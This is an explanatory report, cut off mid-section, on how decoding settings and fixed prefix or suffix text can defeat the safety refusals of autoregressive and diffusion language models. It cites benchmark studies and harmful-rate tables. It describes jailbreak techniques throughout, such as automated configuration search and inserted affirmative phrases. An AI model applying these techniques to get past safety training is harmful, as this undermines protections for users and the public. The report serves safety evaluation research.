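# Automated search over decoding settings to find safety weaknesses in language models

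## How decoding settings turn a model's probabilities into text

A large language model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine probabilities for pieces of text. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns those probabilities into an answer. Whoever runs the model can adjust how random each word choice is, how long the answer may be and, in a newer family of models, which parts of the answer are written first. A model that refuses a harmful request under its default settings (the ones its developer ships or recommends) may comply under others. Researchers have therefore written programs that automatically search for settings under which the model stops refusing.

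A decoding configuration is the set of choices, apart from the weights and the user's request, that determine how a model's probabilities become text. Which choices it includes depends on the kind of model.

### Choosing the next token

Language models work on tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. An autoregressive model writes one token after another, from left to right. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y of L tokens to a prompt x is therefore a product:

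P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so a different pick early on changes all the probabilities after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token sequences. Decoding settings determine which of these sequences can appear and how often.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no chance. Because it looks only one token ahead, it can miss a very probable continuation that starts with a less probable word, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Three settings change those probabilities before the draw.

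Temperature, T, divides the scores before they become probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. As T approaches zero the draw approaches greedy decoding, and since nobody can divide by zero, software usually treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to decode greedily.

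Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If V_k is the set of kept tokens, each token i in V_k gets the probability p_i / Σ_{j in V_k} p_j, and every other token gets zero. Wang and colleagues note that a fixed k works badly at some steps. It excludes good candidates when many words would do about equally well, and includes bad ones when only one or two make sense.

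Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities in the same way. The number of tokens kept therefore varies from step to step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method after observing that most of the probability at each step sits in a small group of tokens, anywhere from one to about a thousand, and that drawing from the long tail outside the group makes text incoherent. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that p is typically between 0.9 and 0.95 and that practitioners almost always combine temperature with one of the two cut-offs.

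Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only four words has to continue "The soup is too" and gives those words scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| salty | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| thin | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 9.0% |
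| loud | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always produces "hot". Raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 2 makes "loud" nearly fifty times as likely, although the model's weights and scores stay the same. Unlike temperature, the cut-offs can make a word impossible. With k = 2, repeated sampling will never produce "thin". The settings also interact. If the software applies temperature before top-p, a threshold of 0.9 keeps two words at T = 0.5, three at T = 1 and all four at T = 2.

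Sampling uses a pseudo-random number generator, so Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same weights, context, settings, generator state and numerical environment produce the same text. Users of a commercial service rarely control all of these. For example, other requests that the provider processes in the same batch can slightly shift the probabilities.

### Filling in a masked answer

A diffusion language model starts from an answer that consists entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, described LLaDA, a model of this type with 8 billion parameters, and much of the safety research on diffusion models uses it or its relatives. Its decoding runs as follows:

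1. The decoder fixes the length of the answer, L, and places L copies of a special mask token after the prompt.
2. The model computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position at once.
3. The decoder picks a candidate token for each masked position, greedily or by sampling. Temperature works here as it does in an autoregressive model.
4. The decoder keeps some of the candidates and returns the others to the masked state. This return is remasking.
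5. The model predicts the remaining masked positions again, now with the kept tokens as context, and the cycle repeats until no mask is left.

In Nie and colleagues' description, time runs from t = 1 (everything masked) to t = 0 (nothing masked). In a step from time t to a smaller time s, the decoder remasks, on average, a share s/t of its new predictions. With eight positions and four equal steps, it remasks three quarters of eight predictions, then two thirds of six, then half of four, then none of the last two, so it keeps two tokens at each step.

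Under this basic scheme, a token stays in place once the decoder has kept it. Some newer decoders can mask tokens they had already accepted, to correct mistakes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "remasking" for this, while most of the safety literature uses it in the narrower sense of step 4. Not every diffusion model uses masks. Google's Gemma Diffusion, for example, begins with random tokens and revises them, a design that Kuleshov and colleagues call uniform-state diffusion.

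### Decoding orders

The decoding order, or unmasking schedule, determines which candidates to keep in step 4. Kim, Shah and colleagues warn in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) against confusing it with settings like top-p, because the decoding order selects which position to fill next, while those settings affect which token goes there. An autoregressive model has no setting for decoding order because it always generates text from left to right.

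*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a safety, privacy and fairness benchmark for diffusion models, compares six orders. In the table, p_i(v) is the probability the model currently gives to token v at masked position i.

| Decoding order | Masked position that the decoder fills next |
|---|---|
| Random | Any, with equal chance |
| Left-to-right | The leftmost |
| Right-to-left | The rightmost |
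| Highest confidence | The one whose best token has the largest p_i(v) |
| Lowest entropy | The one with the smallest H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) log p_i(v) |
| Largest margin | The one with the largest gap between its best and second-best token |

Papers often call the highest-confidence order "low-confidence remasking", because keeping the most confident predictions means remasking the least confident ones.

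The order in which the decoder fills positions can change the text. In a small example, the prompt asks for a breakfast drink, the answer has five positions, and the model gives only four answers a nonzero probability: "Drink iced coffee with milk" (40%), "Drink hot tea with lemon" (35%), "Drink hot coffee with milk" (20%) and "Drink hot tea with milk" (5%). The decoder fills one position per step with the most probable token for that position.

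| Step | Left-to-right | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drink □ □ □ □ | Drink □ □ □ □ |
| 2 | Drink hot □ □ □ | Drink □ □ with □ |
| 3 | Drink hot tea □ □ | Drink □ □ with milk |
| 4 | Drink hot tea with □ | Drink □ coffee with milk |
| 5 | Drink hot tea with lemon | Drink iced coffee with milk |

Going left to right, the decoder reaches the second position early and takes "hot", which has 60% against 40% for "iced". Among the answers that contain "hot", tea is twice as likely as coffee, and lemon follows. The highest-confidence order first fills the two positions that are certain. It then takes "milk", whose 65% beats the best token in either remaining position, and among the answers with milk, coffee stands at 92%. Once coffee is in place, "iced" is twice as likely as "hot". The two answers differ in three words out of five, and the weights played no part in the difference. (The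 left-to-right run also shows the short sight of greedy decoding, since it ends on an answer that is less probable as a whole than the iced coffee.)

The three rules that depend on the model's certainty agree here because each open position has only two candidates. With more candidates, they can pick different positions. Suppose the first position has one token at 55%, one at 25% and four at 5% each, the second is split evenly between two tokens, and the third has one token at 45% and eleven at 5% each. Highest confidence picks the first position, because its top token has the highest probability. Lowest entropy picks the second, which has only two possible tokens and an entropy of 0.69 in natural logarithms, against 1.27 for the first and 2.01 for the third. Largest margin picks the third, where the top token leads the next by 40 points. Kim and colleagues proposed the margin rule to handle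 cases like the even split, where a model can give two tokens high probabilities and the confidence rule may then fill the position even though the choice between them is nearly random.

Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, note that if a model's predictions were perfect, filling one position at a time in any order would produce the same distribution of answers, by the chain rule of probability. This holds for sampling but not for greedy choices, as the breakfast case shows with perfectly consistent probabilities, and Mo and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0. Real models also fall well short of perfect. They are trained to fill in blanks in every possible pattern, and they learn some patterns much better than others.

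Decoding order has large measured effects. In a test by Kim and colleagues, a small diffusion model with unchanged weights solved 6.88% of Sudoku puzzles in random order, 18.51% with highest confidence and 89.49% with largest margin. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked LLaDA to give the answer to an arithmetic problem before the reasoning, and recorded the step, out of 256, at which the answer was complete. For plain additions, this was about step 10 both from left to right and with highest confidence. For the hardest formulas, it was step 13 from left to right and step 203 with highest confidence. The confidence rule kept postponing the uncertain answer, so most of the surrounding text was already in place when the answer appeared.

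### Steps, blocks and length

Three more numbers complete the basic configuration of a diffusion model.

The number of steps determines how many positions the decoder fills at once. With 256 positions, it fills one per step if there are 256 steps and four per step if there are 64. Fewer steps save time, but the decoder chooses the tokens within a step independently of one another. In the breakfast case, a decoder that fills all five positions in a single step with the most probable token at each writes "Drink hot coffee with milk". Neither of the slower runs gave this answer, and its joint probability is only 20%. If the decoder samples each token instead, it will write "Drink iced tea with lemon" about once in eighteen attempts, although the model's joint probability for that answer is zero. Ben-Hamu and colleagues found that quality on programming tasks falls as the number of tokens per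 step rises. Their own decoder uses a threshold instead of a fixed number of steps, and fills more positions at once where the predictions have lower entropy.

Block size limits the order in which the decoder can write tokens. The decoder divides the answer into blocks of B tokens and finishes each block before starting the next one to the right, applying the chosen decoding order within each block. A block size of 1 forces the decoder to write strictly left to right, while a block as long as the answer removes the restriction. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 32 tokens for the LLaDA family, 16 for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and 256 for Gemma Diffusion.

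This setting can greatly change a model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nie and colleagues found that the chat version of LLaDA answered 72.0% correctly with random remasking but only 12.9% with the highest-confidence order over the whole answer. Applying the same order within blocks of 32 tokens raised the score to 73.8%. The score without blocks was so low because the developers had padded short answers with end-of-text tokens during training. The model therefore predicts that token with great confidence in many places, and the highest-confidence order fills the answer with it. The earlier version of the model, which had not gone through that stage of training, scored about the same without blocks (64.7%) as with them (64.4%).

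Generation length is the number of masked positions at the start. An autoregressive model can stop whenever it produces an end-of-text token, but in the basic masked scheme someone has to choose the length beforehand, and the decoder removes whatever follows the first end-of-text token. Developers tune length and block size for each task. For the chat version of LLaDA, Nie and colleagues used a length of 256 with blocks of 8 on GSM8K, and 512 with blocks of 32 on a programming test. For the successor model, *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) reports searching over five lengths from 64 to 1,024 and five block sizes from 8 to 128. The "default settings" of such a model can therefore be several configurations. Mo and colleagues used a length of 256, 256 steps and blocks of 64 as their standard, which gives four blocks and one token per step.

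### Fixed text on both sides of the gap

An autoregressive model can continue an answer that someone else has begun, but it can't directly take account of text after a gap, because it predicts each token only from earlier ones. A diffusion model predicts masked tokens from the visible tokens on both sides, and it has been trained with masks at arbitrary positions. The decoder can therefore hold any positions fixed and fill in the rest. *Dream 7B* (2025) reports that another open diffusion model can fill gaps this way without special training, and that it also lets users set the decoding order.

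A prefix context is fixed text before the part the model must fill in, and a suffix context is fixed text after it. In the breakfast case, holding "lemon" in the last position leaves only one possible answer, hot tea, under every decoding order, so the suffix determines words that come before it. Programmers and editors want this when they ask for a missing line of code or a missing table cell. For a safety evaluator, it means that a diffusion model's configuration includes text as well as numbers, and that the number of possible configurations has no natural limit.

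### Refusals, judges and rates

After a model's main training, developers give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) name two widespread methods in *A2D*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and the training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model's weights using pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. Both methods change the model's probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the words of a refusal become likely and the words of a compliant answer unlikely. The decoder produces a refusal the same way it produces any other text, so the decoding settings can affect it. Getting a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak.

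To count jailbreaks across thousands of responses, researchers use a judge, which is a model or rule that labels each response as harmful or not. Mo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, with standard instructions from an existing benchmark. For their privacy tests, they used a simple rule that counted a leak if the response contained the exact secret.

The harmful rate is the share of responses, one per prompt under a stated configuration, that the judge labels harmful. For N prompts x₁ to x_N, a configuration c and the responses y_i(c),

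HR(c) = (1/N) × (number of prompts i for which the judge labels y_i(c) harmful)

The discovery rate is the share of prompts for which a search finds at least one harmful response within its budget of attempts. Many papers call this the attack success rate. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines its attack success rate by the same formula.

The discovery rate of a search can be much higher than the harmful rate under any single configuration. If each of ten configurations breaks the model's refusal on exactly one of ten prompts, and each does so on a different prompt, the harmful rate is 10% under every configuration, but a search that tries all ten has a discovery rate of 100%. Repeated sampling has a similar effect under a single configuration. If each response to a prompt independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response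 among n is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 64% for n = 50.

Published figures do not always distinguish failure rates under fixed settings from discovery rates. The automatic search in *TrustLDM* works on one prompt at a time, varying the configuration until a judge's score passes a threshold or the search reaches 20 rounds. Mo and colleagues report the result as a "harmful rate", the name they also use for their tests with fixed settings, but in this report's terms it is a discovery rate. A reader who compares the two kinds of figure directly will overestimate how often the model fails under any one configuration.

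### The search problem

An evaluator has a model with fixed weights, a set of N prompts that the model should refuse, a judge, and a set C of allowed configurations. For an autoregressive model, C contains combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p. For a diffusion model, C also contains decoding orders, step counts, block sizes, lengths and, if the evaluator allows them, prefix and suffix contexts. The evaluator tries to find the configurations c in C with the highest HR(c).

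In one variant, the search chooses a separate configuration for each prompt and tries to maximize the discovery rate instead. When decoding is deterministic and the search covers all of C, the discovery rate is at least as high as the highest harmful rate of any single configuration.

Testing every combination of decoding settings soon requires a lot of computation. Mo and colleagues tested six decoding orders, four block sizes, four generation lengths and six arrangements of context (one of them empty), which would make 576 configurations if fully combined. Running them all on the smaller of their two sets of harmful prompts, which has 50, would mean generating and judging 28,800 responses for each model. Varying the temperature, the number of steps or the wording of the contexts would add more.

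## Why a change of settings can undo a refusal

Safety training makes a refusal the most likely answer to a harmful request, but other answers still have some probability. Decoding settings can produce them by allowing unlikely tokens, by getting past the part of the answer that safety training shaped most, or by forcing the answer to include text that doesn't fit a refusal. In some experiments, however, a diffusion model's unsafe drafts turned into refusals while the model was still filling in its answer.

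### Unlikely tokens

Suppose a model is about to write the first token of its answer to a harmful request. It gives a refusal token a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the refusal token, because its probability alone exceeds 0.9. Top-k sampling with k = 4 keeps all four tokens. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises each alternative from 1% to about 7.8%.

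| Settings | Refusal token | Each alternative | At least one alternative in 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 4 | 97% | 1% | 78% |
| T = 2, top-k with k = 4 | 76.7% | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| T = 2, then top-p with p = 0.9 | 83.1% | 8.4% for two, 0% for the third | over 99.9% |

In the last row, the refusal token's probability is below 0.9, so the same cut-off that excluded every alternative at T = 1 now lets in two of them.

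Escaping the refusal token makes answers possible that the default settings had ruled out, though the model may still refuse in other words. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, give this explanation for the higher discovery rates they measured with top-k than with top-p. Their program searches the possible answers to a prompt under one configuration. With the default settings of Llama 3.1 8B (top-p of 0.9 at a temperature of 0.6), it had an average of only about 2.33 candidate tokens at each step. Top-k with k = 20 always leaves 20, however strongly the model favours one. If these numbers held at every step, there would be roughly 4,700 possible ten-token openings under the default settings and 10 trillion under top-k.

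Lin and colleagues also see support for a hypothesis they credit to Huang and colleagues, that safety training overfits to the default settings. For 30 of their 128 prompts, the search found no harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B under the default settings but found one after a small change. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears, because most searches under the default settings ran out of time. Those searches found harmful answers for 24.22% of the prompts and timed out on 69.53%, so they exhausted the possibilities for only eight prompts. They therefore showed at most eight of the 30 to be safe under the default settings, and only within the search's probability limit. A looser cut-off could also produce the pattern without overfitting, by admitting tokens that the default excludes.

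There is little evidence about how temperature affects the safety of diffusion language models. Li and colleagues state that changing it is completely ineffective against jailbreaks, but their test can't show whether one temperature is safer than another. They tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.1 on each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of the five responses was harmful. The attack already had a harmful rate of 93.65% on LLaDA, which left little room for an increase, and the five attempts together raised it to 98.85%.

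Sampling unlikely tokens also can't explain every failure. At temperature 0, a diffusion model's decoder always takes the most probable token at the position it fills, but a different decoding order can still change the answer. If the answer changes from a refusal to compliance, a complying token must have become the most probable one.

### Safety training that fades after the first steps

One possible explanation is shallow alignment, a term Xiangyu Qi and colleagues introduced for autoregressive models. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If those tokens form a refusal, the rest of the answer continues it, but otherwise the model continues much as it would have without the training.

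Jeung and colleagues tested whether this also holds for diffusion models. They compared two safety-trained ("aligned") versions of LLaDA with the base model, which has had no such training. For each of 150 harmful prompts, they first had the base model write a harmful response. They then rebuilt that response one token at a time, and at each step compared the predictions of the aligned and base models for the next position to fill. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

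D_k = Σ_v q_aligned(v | x, y_S) × log [ q_aligned(v | x, y_S) / q_base(v | x, y_S) ]

Here x is the prompt, S is the set of k − 1 positions already filled, y_S is the harmful text in those positions, and v runs over the vocabulary. Both distributions are for the position that the decoder fills at step k. If a refusal token has a probability of 97% under the aligned model and 5% under the base model, and all other tokens are treated as a single token, the divergence is about 2.8, using natural logarithms. With probabilities of 10% and 5%, it is about 0.02.

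For both aligned models, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly, whether the decoder filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random. Random order scatters the first few tokens across the answer, so the influence of safety training fades as decoding proceeds, regardless of where in the text the tokens are placed.

The measurement is limited because any two competent models would agree more at later steps. Each of these steps fills gaps in harmful text that the base model wrote, and fewer words fit a gap as more text surrounds it. But the decline in divergence is not inevitable, since a model with the additional A2D training that Jeung and colleagues designed (covered in a later section) kept a large divergence throughout the same procedure. The usual safety training evidently gives a model little practice in refusing halfway through an answer.

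A decoding configuration that avoids a refusal in the first steps therefore meets little resistance afterwards.

### Early tokens that stay in place

A basic diffusion decoder never revises a token it has kept, and all later predictions depend on that token. Li and colleagues call the result denoising-path dependence (denoising is the usual name for gradually filling in the masks). This could undo a refusal. Suppose the model gives a refusal word a 60% probability at the first position, and gives a numeral that would start a list an 80% probability at a later position. A left-to-right decoder keeps the refusal word. A highest-confidence decoder keeps the numeral first, and the refusal word may then drop to 30% and lose its place to another word, even though neither decoder has used an unlikely token.

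Li and colleagues found signs of such competition inside LLaDA. They examined the first three steps and the first eight positions of its answers to disguised harmful requests. In one deep layer, refusal words and compliance words had high probabilities at the same time, at different positions. This observation is based on only a handful of prompts. To test whether the decoder's choice between refusal and compliance words matters, the team replaced the highest-confidence order with a random one.

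| | LLaDA, highest confidence | LLaDA, random | Dream, highest confidence | Dream, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, disguised requests | 23.95% | 20.65% | 3.30% | 2.30% |
| Harmful rate, an attack with fixed text around gaps | 98.65% | 95.96% | 99.23% | 79.23% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.68% | 63.91% | 77.48% | 70.58% |

Random order lowered the rate of harmful responses in each case, though mostly by a few percentage points. It also made the models worse at mathematics and their text less fluent. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and quality, which they observed in four diffusion models. However, their judge was instructed to label filler and irrelevant text as safe, so some of the drop in harmful responses may come from botched answers rather than refusals.

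Fixing a token by hand has a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues forced LLaDA to start its answers to disguised requests with a word of apology, the rate of harmful answers was 24.3% lower. When they forced it to start its answers to plain harmful requests with a word of agreement, the rate was 76.9% higher. The sizes of these effects are not comparable because the prompts differed. LLaDA refuses most plain harmful requests, so the rate had a lot of room to rise. Many of the disguised requests had not produced harmful answers even without the forced apology, which left less room for the rate to fall.

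In runs of 64 steps, the team inserted the apology at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, always at the first position. The apology helped less the later they inserted it, and an early insertion lowered the harmful rate by about 22.6% more than one in the middle of the run.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found a similar pattern with a gentler intervention. They ran 100 harmful prompts, some with an attack added, on the base and safety-trained versions of LLaDA and Dream. At one chosen step, if a refusal word was already the top candidate at some masked position, they made the decoder keep it. In the base models, doing this at the very first steps lowered the harmful rate, but when they did it after step 8, the rate moved back towards its usual level. In the safety-trained models, the benefit was gone by about steps 16 to 32. Part of this decline in benefit comes from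 the design, since the decoder carried on as normal whenever no refusal word was the top candidate, which may happen more often later in a run. Li and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they forced the word in regardless.

An affirmative token may remain effective later in a run than a refusal token. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, by Yamabe and Sakuma, reports that a single affirmative token inserted at an intermediate step can steer the whole answer towards harmful content, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026). Shallow alignment would explain this difference. By the middle of a run, safety training has little influence left to counteract a token that favours compliance, while a refusal token inserted late has to outweigh everything already written.

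### Text on both sides of the gap

A diffusion model uses the text on both sides of a gap to fill it, so fixed text near the end of an answer can change how the answer begins. The fixed text is also in place before the first decoding step, so it acts like a token that the decoder kept as early as possible.

Wang, Shi and colleagues used this to separate when a token enters an answer from where it appears in the text. Before decoding began, they inserted a short phrase at one of five places in a 128-token answer, and the decoder filled in the rest. They gave the safety-trained models a phrase of agreement and the base models a phrase of refusal. The table gives the rates of harmful answers to plain harmful requests.

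| Model and inserted phrase | No phrase | At the start | 12.5% in | 25% in | 50% in | 75% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, agreement | 1.29% | 93.93% | 71.88% | 51.12% | 38.34% | 29.71% |
| Dream, safety-trained, agreement | 1.92% | 74.12% | 31.63% | 20.45% | 5.11% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86.26% | 7.67% | 16.61% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream, base, refusal | 66.45% | 10.86% | 24.60% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

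Placing a few words of agreement three quarters of the way through the answer made LLaDA's harmful rate about 23 times as high. Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that tokens generated early affect safety wherever they appear in the answer, and most strongly at the start. The results for LLaDA support this, but those for Dream support it less. A phrase in the second half of the answer raised the harmful rate of the safety-trained Dream model by only about three points, and a phrase at the 75% mark lowered the base model's rate by only six. Li and colleagues suggest that Dream may have inherited mature safety behaviour from Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model whose weights it was initialised from. This might also explain why Dream relies more on the beginning of an answer, though nobody has tested it.

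More fixed text leaves less room for a refusal. Jeung and colleagues gave models a harmful answer with one sentence missing and had them fill the gap. Dream's harmful rate exceeded 60% with each of the conventional kinds of safety training they tried. An apology fits poorly in the middle of a set of instructions, and a model trained to predict missing words from their surroundings will favour words that fit. Jeung and colleagues link this to their KL result, since an attacker who supplies part of the answer in effect starts the decoder several steps into a run, after the influence of safety training has faded.

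### Unsafe drafts that turn into refusals

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that more steps can make an answer safer, which would mean that early tokens don't settle everything. They attacked LLaDA 1.5 with a method that uses the model's gradients to find text to add to a prompt. The rate of harmful answers was 16%, compared with about 50% that another study had reported for the autoregressive model Llama 3 8B. In the recorded runs, words of agreement sometimes appeared in early steps and were later replaced by a refusal.

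To describe this, He and colleagues define a safe region S, the set of all safe texts, and measure how far a partly finished answer is from it. If x_t is the state of the answer with t steps left to run, the distance is the probability that the text is not safe:

D(x_t, S) = 1 − P(x_t ∈ S)

Nobody can list all safe texts, so the team estimates the distance by sampling. At each step they draw N texts from the model and count those that contain a phrase from a fixed list, such as an apology or a statement that something is illegal:

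D̂(x_t, S) = 1 − (number of sampled texts with a listed phrase) / N

They then assume that every step shrinks the distance by some factor α_t, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

D(x_{t−1}, S) ≤ α_t × D(x_t, S)

This is the stepwise-reduction assumption. If an attack leaves the answer at a distance of at most δ with t* steps to go, multiplying the factors gives a limit on the probability of an unsafe final answer:

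D(x_0, S) ≤ δ × α_1 × α_2 × … × α_{t*}

If δ = 0.8, 32 steps remain and the factor is 0.9 at every step, the limit is about 2.7%. If the factor is 0.99, the limit is 58%. The protection depends on the size of the factors, which the theory doesn't specify. He and colleagues present the assumption as a hypothesis motivated by an analogy to thermodynamics.

The main evidence is that the estimated distance, averaged over 100 prompts, fell during decoding on LLaDA 1.5. The team reports the same trend for LLaDA and Dream. Several automated attacks that rewrite prompts also worked less well on the three diffusion models than on GPT-4o. When a harmful request is embedded in a larger, harmless-looking task, the suppression fails and the distance stays high throughout decoding.

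The estimate is a crude measure of safety because it only detects certain phrases. For one attack on LLaDA, 66% of responses contained no listed phrase, but a judge model labelled only 18% of all responses harmful. The estimate also counts a response as safe if it apologizes and then complies. Some of the fall may also occur because early samples are too garbled to contain any complete phrase. The assumption requires the distance to shrink at every step for each prompt, which a falling average over many prompts does not establish.

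The gradient-based test has another weakness as evidence about diffusion decoding. He and colleagues forced LLaDA 1.5 to write strictly from left to right to make the comparison with autoregressive models fair. The model therefore could not fill in words in any order, which is what distinguishes a diffusion model, and the opening words of its answer became permanent first. The low harmful rate might reflect LLaDA's training, or the difficulty of using this attack on a different kind of model, as much as any correction during decoding.

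### When commitment and correction can both hold

The two accounts conflict on timing. In He and colleagues' formula, a disturbance early in the run should do less damage than a late one because it has more steps in which to fade. But studies by Li and colleagues and by Wang, Shi and colleagues found that early tokens matter most.

The disagreement shrinks once we separate kept tokens from provisional ones, which the decoder remasks and the model can change at the next step. A draft that looks harmful may be almost entirely provisional, in which case a refusal can still replace it. The distance to the safe region can therefore fall substantially without the decoder revising any token it has kept.

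Provisional refusals can disappear in the same way. Wang, Shi and colleagues checked whether a refusal word was ever the top candidate at any of the first 16 positions of each answer. This happened in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe runs and 96% of Dream's, but the decoder kept a refusal word in only 4.1% and 2% of these runs, compared with 98% and 100% of the safe ones. Safe and unsafe runs differed in how long the refusal lasted. On LLaDA, refusal words held a noticeable share of the probability for an average of 21.3 consecutive steps in safe runs and 7.4 in unsafe runs. On Dream, the averages were 18.8 and 4.9.

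These figures suggest how the settings could affect whether the model refuses. A refusal that is the top candidate for seven steps becomes part of the answer only if the decoder fills that position during those steps, which depends on the decoding order. The number of steps also matters, because a run with fewer steps makes more tokens permanent at a time, before the model can adjust its predictions to any of them. However, the data show only a correlation, and a refusal may last longer simply because the model was already more likely to refuse that prompt.

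Once the decoder has permanently kept a harmful token, later steps seldom neutralize it. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) scored each of LLaDA's output tokens by how closely the model's internal representation of it matched a pattern typical of harmful content. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of the tokens that were risky when the decoder kept them were still risky 32 steps later, and 72% were after 96 steps. In failed jailbreaks, the figures were 64% and 60%. Kept tokens cannot change, so a lower score means that the surrounding text has made them more innocent. Most risky tokens remained risky even in failed jailbreaks, so a model can apparently refuse despite them, for instance by naming a dangerous activity and then declining to explain it.

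Later correction is thus most plausible when an attack changes only the prompt, the decoder has kept few tokens, and those tokens still allow a refusal. There is least room for correction when the configuration itself supplies part of the answer, because that text is fixed from the start and every prediction has to fit it. He and colleagues accept a version of this limit, noting that a harmful structure is hard to suppress once the early steps have established it.

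Newer decoders that can mask accepted tokens again would weaken the distinction between kept and provisional text, and might allow more correction. The experiments on LLaDA and Dream that support stepwise reduction did not use such decoders, so they do not show how much more correction would be possible.

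## What fixed grids of settings show in diffusion models

When the text around a gap is fixed, a diffusion model has little room to refuse, so added context should matter more than the other decoding settings. Mo and colleagues tested this in the static part of TrustLDM by running the same prompts through a fixed grid of contexts, decoding orders, block sizes and lengths. Context did matter most, but the settings also interacted. A decoding order that was harmless by itself could nearly double a model's rate of harmful output once context was added.

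The team tested the chat versions of four open models: LLaDA, Dream, LLaDA 1.5, and LLaDA-MoE. LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA after further reinforcement learning. LLaDA-MoE is a related model, trained separately, that activates only some of its weights for each token.

### What the added text does

For the safety tests, Mo and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful questions from AdvBench and all the misuse requests in JailbreakBench, each in six arrangements. One leaves the answer entirely masked. Three add a suffix after the masks: a warning about the consequences of the task, one sentence that treats the requested answer as already written, or about three sentences on the benefits of having it. The last two put an affirmative opening before the masks and either the one-sentence suffix or the longer one about benefits after them.

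The table gives harmful rates on the AdvBench questions, averaged over six decoding orders, with 256 tokens in blocks of 64.

| Added text | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | LLaDA-MoE | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Cautionary suffix | 36% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Short suffix | 73% | 72% | 9% | 11% |
| Long suffix | 61% | 47% | 12% | 27% |
| Prefix and short suffix | 90% | 93% | 59% | 60% |
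| Prefix and long suffix | 87% | 83% | 60% | 81% |

The JailbreakBench results are similar, and no model exceeds 3% without context. LLaDA-MoE and Dream largely withstand a short suffix, but adding an affirmative prefix removes most of that resistance.

In the oddest result, a warning makes LLaDA twelve times as likely to give a harmful answer. Mo and colleagues conclude that these models are highly sensitive to text after the gap, whether or not it is meant to be benign. But the warnings describe what people could do with the requested material, which implies that the material has just appeared. In the privacy tests, the "safe" suffix is an unrelated sentence about a coral reef, and it changed each model's average leakage rate by at most about three points. So the content of a suffix probably matters more than its presence, though a proper check would also need an unrelated sentence after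 the harmful questions.

Similarly, the drop from 73% with short suffixes to 61% with long ones can't be attributed to length alone, because the suffixes also differ in content. Mo and colleagues found that LLaDA sometimes described the benefits mentioned in the long suffix instead of answering the question. They attributed this to weak instruction-following.

The grid also has no arrangement with only a prefix, so it is hard to tell how much of the 90% comes from the combination. Adding the prefix to a short suffix raised LLaDA's rate by 17 points and Dream's by 49, but the prefix might do as much by itself.

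### Orders that matter only with context

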